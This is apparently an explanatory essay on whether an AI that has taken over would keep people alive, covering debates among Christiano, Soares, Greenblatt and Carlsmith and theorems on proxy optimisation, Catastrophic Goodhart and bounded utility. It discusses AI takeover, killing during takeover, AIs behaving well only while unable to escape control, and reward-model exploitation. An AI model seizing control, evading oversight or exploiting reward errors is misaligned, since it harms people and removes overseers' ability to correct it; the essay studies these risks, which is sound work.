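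In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs will ultimately reach. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while the oceans boil would take less than that, and keeping only digital copies of their minds might take about a trillionth.

| What the AI gives up or provides | Estimated cost | Source of the estimate |
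|---|---|---|
| A hole in its solar shell that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| 100 watts for each of eight billion people | 2 × 10^−15 of the Sun's output | 800 GW from Yudkowsky, divided by the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts |
| Whatever it would gain by killing everyone | 10^−12 to 10^−9 of its resources | Christiano |
| A preserved Earth | less than 10^−9 of long-run resources | Greenblatt |
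| Digital copies of people | about 10^−12 of long-run resources | Greenblatt |

These figures are estimates rather than measurements. The first assumes that the hole moves with the Earth. A fixed gap wide enough for the whole orbit would let through about 4 × 10^−5 of the sunlight, nearly 100,000 times as much.

The lower rows also compare the loss with everything the AI will eventually own. On the day it takes over, it can reach only what is on Earth, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect even an AI with limited wants to start by stripping the planet. Waiting a month is a small loss only for a patient AI. Suppose it values each year's results 1% less than those of the year before. Delaying everything by a month would then lose it about 0.08% of the total value, which is about 800,000 times larger than a billionth. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons a slight concern for people might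 not be enough, along with industrial races between AIs that can't coordinate. He also thinks extremely slight concern would do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself, when people may still be in the way.

Yudkowsky and Soares use chimpanzees as an example of animals that human concern has failed to protect. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and work to save them. Hardly anyone wishes chimpanzees harm, but people want land and timber, and they can use the chimpanzees' territory as well as their own.

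The comparison shows that concern can be real and still lose to other people's indifference. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI would spend a billionth of its resources on people. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and a billionth of that is $100,000, far less than loggers and farmers get from the forests of central Africa. The people who clear the forest are also mostly not the people who love chimpanzees, whereas a single AI that cared slightly would be weighing its own concern against its own other wants. It would also have a far larger budget, and choices on a small budget can be a poor guide to choices on a large one. Even so, humanity has already become much richer without making chimpanzees safe.

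### What kind of concern an AI might have

In 2023, Christiano and Soares argued at length about how likely an AI is to care about people even slightly. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects most of what they wrote.

Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping whatever weak agents exist get what they want. He thought humanity's share was well over a millionth. As he understood them, Yudkowsky and Soares gave about a 90% chance that an AI's share would be below a trillionth. He found it striking to be so confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

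Christiano argued that kindness isn't an arbitrary trait to ask about, because any creature that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will kill it. He said the complaint that he had picked a human trait and expected to find it everywhere would be fair about art, since we ask about art only because people happen to make it. Training also gives AIs some reasons to be kind, since they learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and do better when they appear kind themselves. Selection against a very small amount of kindness would be extremely weak.

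He also argued that messy preferences make kindness more likely, because each separate preference is another chance for one to be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning to conclude that at least one preference will be insatiable. Both conclusions can be true of the same AI. But a single insatiable preference is enough to make the AI want more resources, whereas a kind preference must also outweigh the others in determining how the AI uses the Earth.

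Soares replied that the hard part was what exactly the AI's concern for people would consist of. He agreed that people might well enjoy their future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But an AI could instead grant every wish people make, and only the most careful would survive their own wishes. He also asked what it would do for a baby, whose preferences barely exist yet. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because people who want to help others usually also want to change them a little. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help fish grow into creatures that understand friendship.

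In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares later developed this into an argument that an AI that cared slightly about people might prefer altered people to existing ones. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to make changes too. It might steer our development towards something it found more agreeable, or hold us to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted nearly all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions.

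They also distinguish two meanings of "slightly aligned". An AI might have all human values but give them very little weight, so that people eventually get a small share of the universe and the AI uses it well. Or it might have only a few humanlike drives, such as a version of curiosity. The second sort of AI could give those drives a great deal of weight and still provide nothing that people want. Their extreme case is an AI that has every human value except the desire for novelty and so might repeat the same best day for ever.

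This is edge instantiation again, with "caring about people" in place of "smiles", and it has the same limits as evidence. A long list of bad ways to care shows that they are conceivable, but not how probable they are, because one could also list many acceptable ways, and training doesn't pick from such lists at random.

Christiano objected that ordinary helpfulness avoids most of the items. Someone who tries to help people and finds that they hate the plan will usually try something else, and that takes no deep theory of what those people would want on reflection. Soares answered that people might never hate the plan, because they could agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

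The exchange led him to give somewhat more weight to the possibility that a random AI would warp existing people instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument might support a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for this, and said he wasn't sure whether he would put the probability of death above 90%. Christiano said that if the AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to people, the difference between survival and storage as a recording was important, but that at a billionth he didn't think people had to die at all.

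Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried instead that an AI's concern for existing people wouldn't survive its own reflection. He compared it to concern for the gods of the sky and the spirits that make plants grow. People lost that concern because their view of the world changed and no longer included such beings, not because they decided to be cruel. Habryka suggested that a much more intelligent mind might likewise find "existing", "weak" and "preferences" to be confused ideas. Greenblatt replied that this seemed to imply that humans, if they reflected for long enough, would let humanity go extinct and use the resources for something else. He found that implausible, and thought most people would still want to preserve anyone who didn't want to die.

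### Carlsmith's critique

Everything so far concerns an AI that already has control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how it would come to have it. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, and he wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic. He grants them a great deal. If an AI has long-term goals that are even slightly wrong, and it optimises for them extremely hard, he accepts that the result would be worth almost nothing to people. (He also thinks that nobody has worked out the theory behind this rigorously, and he finds Russell's brief statement of it insufficient. Theorems about omitted values make parts of it more exact.)

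Carlsmith doubts the book's claim that an AI will have many complicated preferences, and so at least one insatiable one. It might instead end up with a single strange goal, such as some version of reward. His more important objection is that one insatiable preference need not determine what the AI does. An open-ended drive gives an AI a reason to take over the world, but the AI may have stronger reasons not to. It may be averse to lying or killing, fear the consequences of a failed attempt, and be fairly content with what it can get by behaving well. A single ambitious drive will decide the matter only if the AI is so dominant that takeover has no downside for it.

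An AI with an insatiable want for tokens may or may not attempt a takeover, depending on how much it values getting more tokens and how difficult people have made the attempt. Carlsmith thinks this matters most for AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone builds something stronger.

In a further reply, which bears directly on edge instantiation, Carlsmith suggests that a safe AI should use its rules as a filter. It should reject any plan that involves lying or seizing power and then choose among the rest, rather than look for the most honest plan conceivable. An image classifier can reliably recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even though its idea of a cat differs from ours, but producing the most catlike image possible would push that idea to its extreme and expose every difference. Similarly, an AI whose idea of honesty was slightly off (he calls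 the variant "schmonesty") might still reject the plans that matter.

Carlsmith admits that an AI that uses rules in this way may still look for the nearest plan they allow. He also concedes that the rules need enough weight to restrain the AI, but not so much that they make it useless. He calls relying on superintelligent AIs with alien motives "extremely scary", although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

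Commenters on the essay pressed the first of these points. Researchers introduced the idea of a "corrigible" AI, one that accepts correction and shutdown, to avoid a conflict between an AI's plans and its rules. One commenter said that Carlsmith's version keeps this conflict, and that a smarter AI will get better at finding ways round the rules. Another reply was that we may learn little from good behaviour under today's conditions, because an AI that wanted only reward would work well while it couldn't escape control and could well behave differently once it could.

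Neither side has much evidence about an AI that could take over, because nobody has observed one. Carlsmith weakens the inference from "some part of this AI is insatiable" to "this AI will seize everything", but he doesn't claim to show that people would be safe from an AI that had already done so.

### How much the first people would have to be worth

Greenblatt's notes give probabilities for that second case, in which an AI has taken over. He guesses there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because others might reward them for it. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20%, so the chance that the motive exists and suffices is about 70%. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and a few other causes, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes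 the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

A reader who shared many of his intuitions gave much lower figures, putting the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. Only about 1% of that came from preferences that AIs might pick up in training. The rest came mainly from the hope that an AI would keep people because it expected to meet and trade with aliens who cared about them.

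The reader also gave an example in which an AI loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing all eight billion people would lose it eight billion units, as much as it gains from eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to spare everyone. But it gains only 10 units from each star it lets people use, so it never gives them more than they need to stay alive.

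Whether such an AI spares people depends on how much it would have to give up, as a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes clear. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. At 1,000 units per star, that galaxy is worth 10^14 units, or 12,500 times as much as eight billion lives at one unit each. The AI in the reader's example would therefore kill everyone to gain a galaxy. It would spare them only if it valued each person at more than 12.5 stars, which no longer sounds like a slight concern for people.

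The commenter objected that Greenblatt had too easily inferred that an AI that cares slightly about people would give them a slight share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and has no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant that the AI actually gives up a billionth of its resources for people's survival when it has the choice. He distinguished this from a slight preference, where an AI prefers that people survive but would always choose a galaxy over their survival.

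That answer removes the fallacy, but it also makes the AI's willingness to spend resources on people part of the definition. It is still an empirical question how much an AI that cares about actual people would value giving them slightly more when they have almost nothing, compared with using the same resources for its other goals.

Whether an AI would spare people depends on its other goals as much as on how much it cares about people. Suppose an AI has 10^30 units of resources, making a token takes one unit, and sparing people takes a billionth of the total, or 10^21 units. In both cases below, it values sparing people exactly as much as having two tokens instead of one. If its utility from tokens is linear, sparing people is worth 1, but using those resources for tokens is worth 10^21, so the people die. If its utility is logarithmic, sparing people is worth 0.69, and using the last billionth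 of its resources for tokens adds only about 0.000000001. It spares them, and would do so even if it cared several hundred million times less.

People seem to have the kind of concern Christiano and Greenblatt describe. Greenblatt thinks that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, although a galaxy could support vastly more lives. But nobody has ever faced that choice, and most of what we know about human generosity comes from sums of money that people hardly miss. The commenter accepted that concern sometimes works as a share of resources in humans, and in a mind that resembles a parliament whose factions each control part of the budget. One faction in a billion could then spend its billionth on people without outbidding anyone. But the commenter thought this poorly described an AI that learns from reward by trial and error.

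Asking an AI about its priorities may not settle which description fits. The commenter imagined a model that chooses what to do with each galaxy and sometimes chooses a preserved Earth. If a single choice is enough and the model picks people 1% of the time, people will get some galaxies. If preserving them takes ten steps, and the model chooses again at each step with the same odds, it completes the plan with a probability of 10^−20. A model could therefore show slight concern for people whenever someone asked it a quick question, but almost never act on that concern in sustained work.

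## Theorems about objectives that omit or misweigh what people value

Russell remarked only briefly that an optimiser pushes unconstrained features to extreme values, and Carlsmith thought this observation needed a more rigorous theory. Several groups have turned parts of it into theorems. The theorems' assumptions are explicit, so readers can see which ones the bad outcomes depend on.

### A proxy that leaves something out

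*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants a robot to improve the world but can't write down everything that matters. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. The robot gets a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

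The attributes compete for the same resources. A cost function C rises with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) is at most zero. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, or floor, such as zero for the number of fish in a lake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the robot moves through feasible states and eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 is that if the robot's changes converge on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute is still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by using those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The final state therefore wasn't the best one by the proxy, so the robot would not have settled there.

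The proof works however much people care about k and however little the robot gains by lowering it. Resources used on an omitted attribute add nothing to the proxy, so the robot moves them to anything that raises the proxy even slightly.

Two of the assumptions can fail, however. One is that the proxy always rises. If it is flat beyond a threshold, like min(x, N), and the robot can reach the threshold with resources to spare, the robot has no reason to lower k any further. But if the proxy is bounded and always rising, like 1 − e^(−x), the robot still gains a little from every unit it takes away from k.

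The other assumption is that attributes only compete. In the model, a higher k always leaves less for everything else, so k can never help to produce something the proxy includes. Real attributes often help each other. For example, a farmer who counts only eggs can't let the hens' health fall to its floor, because dead hens don't lay. But this protects the hens only as far as egg production requires, and on factory farms that is little protection.

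### When an omission is certain to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome in Theorem 1 may not be bad, because people might care little about the omitted attributes or the floors might be high. Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which every omission is harmful if the floors are low enough.

The condition is that, for any level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and give people at least u is compact, meaning that it includes its own edges and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any one direction therefore leads to states that are either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any proxy that omits something and any level of utility, however terrible, a low enough minimum value for an omitted attribute guarantees that the robot will end up at or below that level. If the condition fails,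 the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. People's utility is x + y, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of happiness uses twice as much of the resources as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose a robot maximises a proxy that includes only happiness. If beauty has a floor of zero, the robot raises happiness to 4.25 and leaves no beauty, so the total is 4.25. If beauty could fall to −100, the robot would give up those 100 units to raise happiness by only 0.07, to 4.32, and the total would be about −95.7.

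The guarantee no longer holds if utility and the limit are both linear. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy includes only y. If neither x nor y can fall below zero, the robot chooses y = 5 and x = 0, which gives people a utility of 10, the highest possible. If x can fall to −100, the robot raises y to 105 and people's utility rises to 110. Each unit of x the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which lowers utility by 1 and raises it by 2. These amounts are constant, so the exchange benefits people however long it continues.

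If the proxy had included only x, every exchange of y for x would have made people worse off, and if y could not fall below −100, their utility would have ended at −95. With linear sums, omitting an attribute therefore does harm only if that attribute gives people more utility per unit of resources than the one the robot increases instead.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this ratio an attribute's "sensitivity". It is the marginal utility per unit cost from Gossen's rule, calculated with people's utility function. They assume that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that no attribute's marginal cost gets arbitrarily close to zero. Under these assumptions, they prove that the compactness condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity can fall because people get diminishing returns or because marginal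 cost rises.

Armstrong argued that an AI that had learned people's diminishing returns would spread its efforts over everything they value. But if an AI's objective omits something people value, the same diminishing returns make the omission worse, because the AI takes the last units of the neglected attribute, and those are the units people value most.

### Neth's replacements for the condition

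Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect. It holds in his example of happiness and beauty, but whether people lose depends on where they start. Optimising happiness alone brings the total to 4.25, which is a loss if they start with 3 units of each (a total of 6) but a gain if they start with 2 of each (a total of 4). The theorem guarantees a loss only if the floors are low, which they may not be.

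He also considers the condition too strong, because no utility function with a lower bound satisfies it. Suppose people's utility is 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which lies between 0 and 1. It ranks states in the same order as x + y, and the robot does the same harm as before. But every state has a utility above zero, so the set of feasible states with utility of at least zero is unbounded and therefore not compact.

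Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds if every state that is best for people keeps some omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, if Minimal Balance holds, a robot that maximises the proxy can never reach a best state. "Actual Balance" holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing. His example is a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. If the significance of the papers fell to its minimum, no increase in their number would make up for the loss.

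These conditions apply to bounded utility functions too, because they depend only on how people rank states. Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it amounts to claiming that nothing the proxy offers could make up for losing the omitted attribute. Its advantage is that people can judge this claim case by case, and for some attributes it is obviously true.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use attributes of that kind. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider several ways in which an AI that has taken over the economy could cause human extinction ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe). In the case they adapt from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, people need two kinds of consumption, C₁ and C₂, but the AI's objective includes only C₁. The stock of capital K changes according to

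dK/dt = Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

where Y is output and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Providing C₂ uses up output and adds nothing to the AI's objective, so the AI reduces C₂ to its minimum, which is typically zero. If C₂ is oxygen, fresh water or a survivable air temperature, everyone dies.

The deaths could come long after the takeover if the AI can't provide C₁ without C₂ until it invents some new technology. People would live well until then, so a long period of good results wouldn't show that the objective was complete. They would die once C₂ fell below what they need to survive, even if it never reached zero.

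This result restates Theorem 1 in an economic model, so it isn't independent evidence for the theorem. Growiec and Prettner assume both the takeover and the omission. They also write total consumption as C₁ + C₂, which taken literally would mean that enough C₁ could replace oxygen. But their explanation requires goods that can't replace each other, like those in the utility function √(h·t).

### A recommendation system in numbers

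Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a system that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four attributes. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space.

Suppose each attribute has a floor of zero. The best allocation is 5 of each, because 4 × 5² = 100, and the total utility is 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system raises both to √50, or about 7.07, which leaves nothing for diversity or well-being and reduces the total utility to about 14.14.

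| Attributes in the proxy | Level of each included attribute | Level of each omitted attribute | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | none omitted | 20 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.32 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the system starts with high diversity and well-being. Suppose these are at 6.78 each while revenue and engagement quality are at 2 each, for a total utility of 17.56. As the system moves resources to revenue and engagement quality in equal steps, total utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.14, although the proxy rises the whole time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and find that people eventually lose utility whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Designers who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy was working well.

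Neth measures the damage in two ways. People lose 5.86 units of utility compared with the best possible state, and 3.42 compared with where they started. Measuring diversity and well-being would be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than 5.86. But if all four attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12, people would have gained from the incomplete proxy. The sum of squares is only an illustration, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how much damage a real recommendation system does.

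### Limiting the robot's impact and updating its proxy

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the included attributes as people do, any increase in the proxy is a real gain for people. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at 4. The system can raise revenue and engagement quality to 5.83 each without touching the other two, which increases total utility from 12 to 19.66. But if diversity and well-being start at 6.78, all the resources are already in use. The system then can't increase the total, even though trading some diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement quality could raise it to 20. The designers would also have to make the robot protect a long list of attributes that they were unable to write down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this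 is difficult.

Their other remedy is to update the proxy. A person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a vast amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The person's safest choice is to switch such a robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for an included one.

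With an efficient robot, the person should include the most sensitive attributes. In the recommendation system, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. Sensitivity starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.074 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should include the first pair. They should stop when all four attributes reach 5, because every sensitivity is then 0.1 and no exchange is worth making. Each step is a guaranteed improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it. People can eventually reach the best state by combining the two remedies, so that the robot trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leaves the rest alone.

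Neth mainly objects that finding the sensitivities requires measuring every attribute as well as true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a more modest version in which people let the robot optimise until things start to get worse and then stop it. They then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to know, because the harm may be delayed or have some other cause. If the AI in Growiec and Prettner's model stops providing oxygen only after a new invention, people will notice the problem too late to act. Both versions also assume that the robot will let people change its proxy or switch it off.

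### Proxies that include everything but weigh it wrongly

Neth also criticises the model for considering only proxies that omit something. A proxy can include every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. If true utility is a weighted sum of x and y and nobody knows the weights, a designer might use x + y. A proxy might also consist entirely of things that people don't value but that usually accompany things they do value.

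In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that give the wrong weights to what people value. They assume that a trained AI cares about every attribute people care about and always prefers more of each. Its objective may still differ from people's in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Cross and colleagues call such an objective a "tradeoff proxy".

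In their example, an AI runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its objective depends on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy worse ones and serve more. Under some tradeoff proxy, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices customer satisfaction completely. Satisfaction counts towards the proxy, but the extra meals always add more than the lost satisfaction subtracts.

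The general theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, which is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If there is a limit to how much of each attribute is possible, then for every point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks that point highest. The worst point on the frontier, by people's standards, therefore determines how bad the outcome can be. In the restaurant example, that could be the point with the most meals and the least satisfaction. This is usually not the worst possible state, since the AI could also have served very few meals and satisfied nobody. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

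In simple cases, weights also have to be very wrong to do great damage. If the proxy for the recommendation system gives revenue twice its correct weight, the system chooses 7.56 of revenue and 3.78 of each other attribute. The total is 18.90, much better than the 14.14 from omitting two attributes. With ten times the correct weight, the total drops to 12.81.

When utility is a weighted sum of attributes that can't go below zero, limited errors in the weights cause only a limited loss. If every weight in the proxy is one to two times the correct weight, then the proxy's value for any state is also one to two times the true value. The state that the AI chooses must therefore have at least half the true value of the best one. This guarantee doesn't cover omitted attributes, because their weight in the proxy is zero, which isn't within any factor of the correct weight.

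### Proxies that agree with people almost everywhere

Cross and colleagues also consider a test that ignores attributes and compares only the scores that people and the AI give to whole states of the world. A proxy passes if the scores rarely differ. They call a proxy "catastrophic" if an AI that optimises it with ever greater power is certain to bring about the worst state by people's standards.

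Their example for a world with finitely many states is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning only one of them, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. A catastrophic proxy differs from these scores in only one of the four states, the crash, which it scores 1. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy could match people's scores on more than 99.9999% of them and still rank a crash first.

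Cross and colleagues prove that if people don't consider any state perfect, one wrong score is always enough to make a proxy catastrophic. If people give some states the maximum score of 1, a proxy is catastrophic only if it is wrong about all of those states and the worst one. This holds for scores with at least three different values. People are therefore safer if they would be completely happy with many different outcomes.

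In a world that can vary continuously, no test of this kind excludes every catastrophic proxy. The proof takes people's own scores and adds a narrow spike that gives the worst state the highest score. The spike can be made narrow enough to pass, however rarely the test allows the proxy's scores to differ from people's. If the spike covered a billionth of the states that the test samples from, a million random samples would have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it.

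These theorems are compatible with *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which shows that a low enough expected error guarantees a good result. In the finite world, too, a strict enough test excludes every catastrophic proxy, though it may have to allow no errors at all. The results also support Carlsmith's distinction between recognising something and producing its most extreme example. An AI with one of these proxies would judge nearly every state correctly if asked, but would choose the worst state if it could choose freely.

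The theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues stress. They describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural", and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would suit people well. Calculating the chance of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody knows which language would match a given training process.

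There is no obvious reason why a training error would put a spike exactly at the worst state. A spike in a random place would lead an AI to a random state, which would almost certainly not be the worst. But if the AI can rearrange matter freely, a random state would probably still be very bad, because hardly any arrangement of atoms contains living people. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how hard an AI optimises, for example by building quantilisers, rather than rely only on tests before deployment.

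### Rare errors in a learned reward

Chatbot developers already use one such limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from people's ratings. To stop the chatbot from exploiting errors in that model, developers usually subtract from its reward a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the chatbot before this training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the trained model P gives an output x the probability P(x), and the base model Q gives it Q(x), the divergence is

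D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty is enough. They write the reward for each output as V + X, where V is the output's true utility and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how common very large errors are. Errors are light-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential, which makes very large errors more likely.

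Suppose the chatbot picks out the outputs whose errors exceed some large number t and produces them with probability 10/t. The table shows the KL divergence when the base model's chance of such an error is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^(−t) (light-tailed).

| Size of error, t | How often the chatbot produces such outputs | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
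| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every row with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the light tail. With a light tail, the chatbot has to move the same distance from the base model however large the errors are. With a heavy tail, it can get the same reward with less and less divergence by producing more extreme outputs less often. If it produces them slightly more often than in the table, the reward grows without limit while the divergence still shrinks to zero.

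Meanwhile, true utility gains nothing. In the last row, the chatbot behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time, and Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably when the divergence is this small. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though it is milder than the catastrophes in the other theorems, since people end up about where they started. It also closely fits the saturation argument, with the allowed divergence as the chatbot's budget and the reward model's errors as a worthless good whose price falls towards zero.

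Again, this shows that such a chatbot is possible, not that training would produce it. In the last row, the base model produces these outputs once in 10^18 attempts, so they might never come up in training. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which could allow true utility to grow too.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility can grow without limit as developers relax the penalty. But errors probably do depend on true utility. In one of their counterexamples, errors occur only in outputs of middling quality. Selecting the highest-scoring outputs then selects those with the largest errors, so average quality doesn't improve, even though the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why other researchers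 have measured true performance falling as training increases reward.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model works with) and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for sequences with very high scores also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have increased the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding 13.35 to the divergence. This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but both models are small, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

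A limit on the reward for each output prevents this failure. If no output can earn more than 10 points, a chatbot that produces high-scoring outputs 0.001% of the time gains at most about a ten-thousandth of a point from them. To gain much more, it has to produce them often, which incurs a substantial penalty. Limiting only the average reward doesn't work, because the chatbot can still bring the average close to the limit with a few enormous errors. It then does best by staying near the base model, so true utility also stays near the base model's level.

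The limit on each output removes the enormous rewards, but the reward may still measure the wrong thing. Theorem 1 applies to bounded proxies as long as they always rise, and the catastrophic proxies that Cross and colleagues construct from people's scores never give a state more than 1. Kwa and colleagues add that a limit can itself make a reward less accurate. Their example is an AI that trades shares, where very large gains and losses matter. Suppose developers limit the reward for each trade to between −1 and 1. A strategy that makes $1 on 99% of trades and loses $1 million on the rest earns an average reward of 0.98, although it loses about $10,000 per trade on average.

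## Whether a ceiling on utility stops the spending

A limit on the reward for each output stops a chatbot from gaining much by producing rare outputs with enormous errors. Decision theorists have long debated a similar limit on utility, because an agent with unbounded utility makes strange choices even if its goal is good. A ceiling rules out many of these choices. Whether it also stops an agent from taking every resource it can depends on what it must give up to get them and what else it could do with them.

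### Choices with no best option

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of tokens it has, and someone offers it any number it names. A larger number would always have been better, so the agent has no best choice. The same problem can arise when a resource yields more tokens the later the agent uses it. Waiting another day is always better, so an agent that reasons this way every day never uses the resource and gets nothing.

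A ceiling on utility doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent has a best option. Suppose an agent must pick a number t above 0 and no higher than 1, and its utility is t, except that picking exactly 1 gives it 0. Its utility never exceeds 1, but there is always a better choice than the one it makes, since 0.99 beats 0.9, 0.999 beats 0.99, and so on. Finite resources usually provide a best option, but that option can still be extreme. An agent that can make at most 10^50 tokens makes 10^50.

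In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 tokens if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected number of tokens (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8, and so on), so the expected number is infinite. An agent whose utility is linear in tokens would give up any finite number of them to play. If it won 1,024, it would hand them all back to play again, although its chance of winning more than 1,024 is only 1 in 1,024.

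If no one can pay out more than 2^40 tokens, or about 1.1 trillion, the game's expected value is only 41 tokens. But if an agent assigns even a slight probability to there being no such limit, the expected value is infinite again. Diminishing returns don't solve the problem either. If utility is ln *x*, prizes of e^2, e^4, e^8 and so on have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. For any utility function without a ceiling, someone can design a game with prizes large enough to do this. Capping utility at 1 prevents it, because the expected utility of a game then can't exceed 1 either.

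### Tiny chances of enormous value

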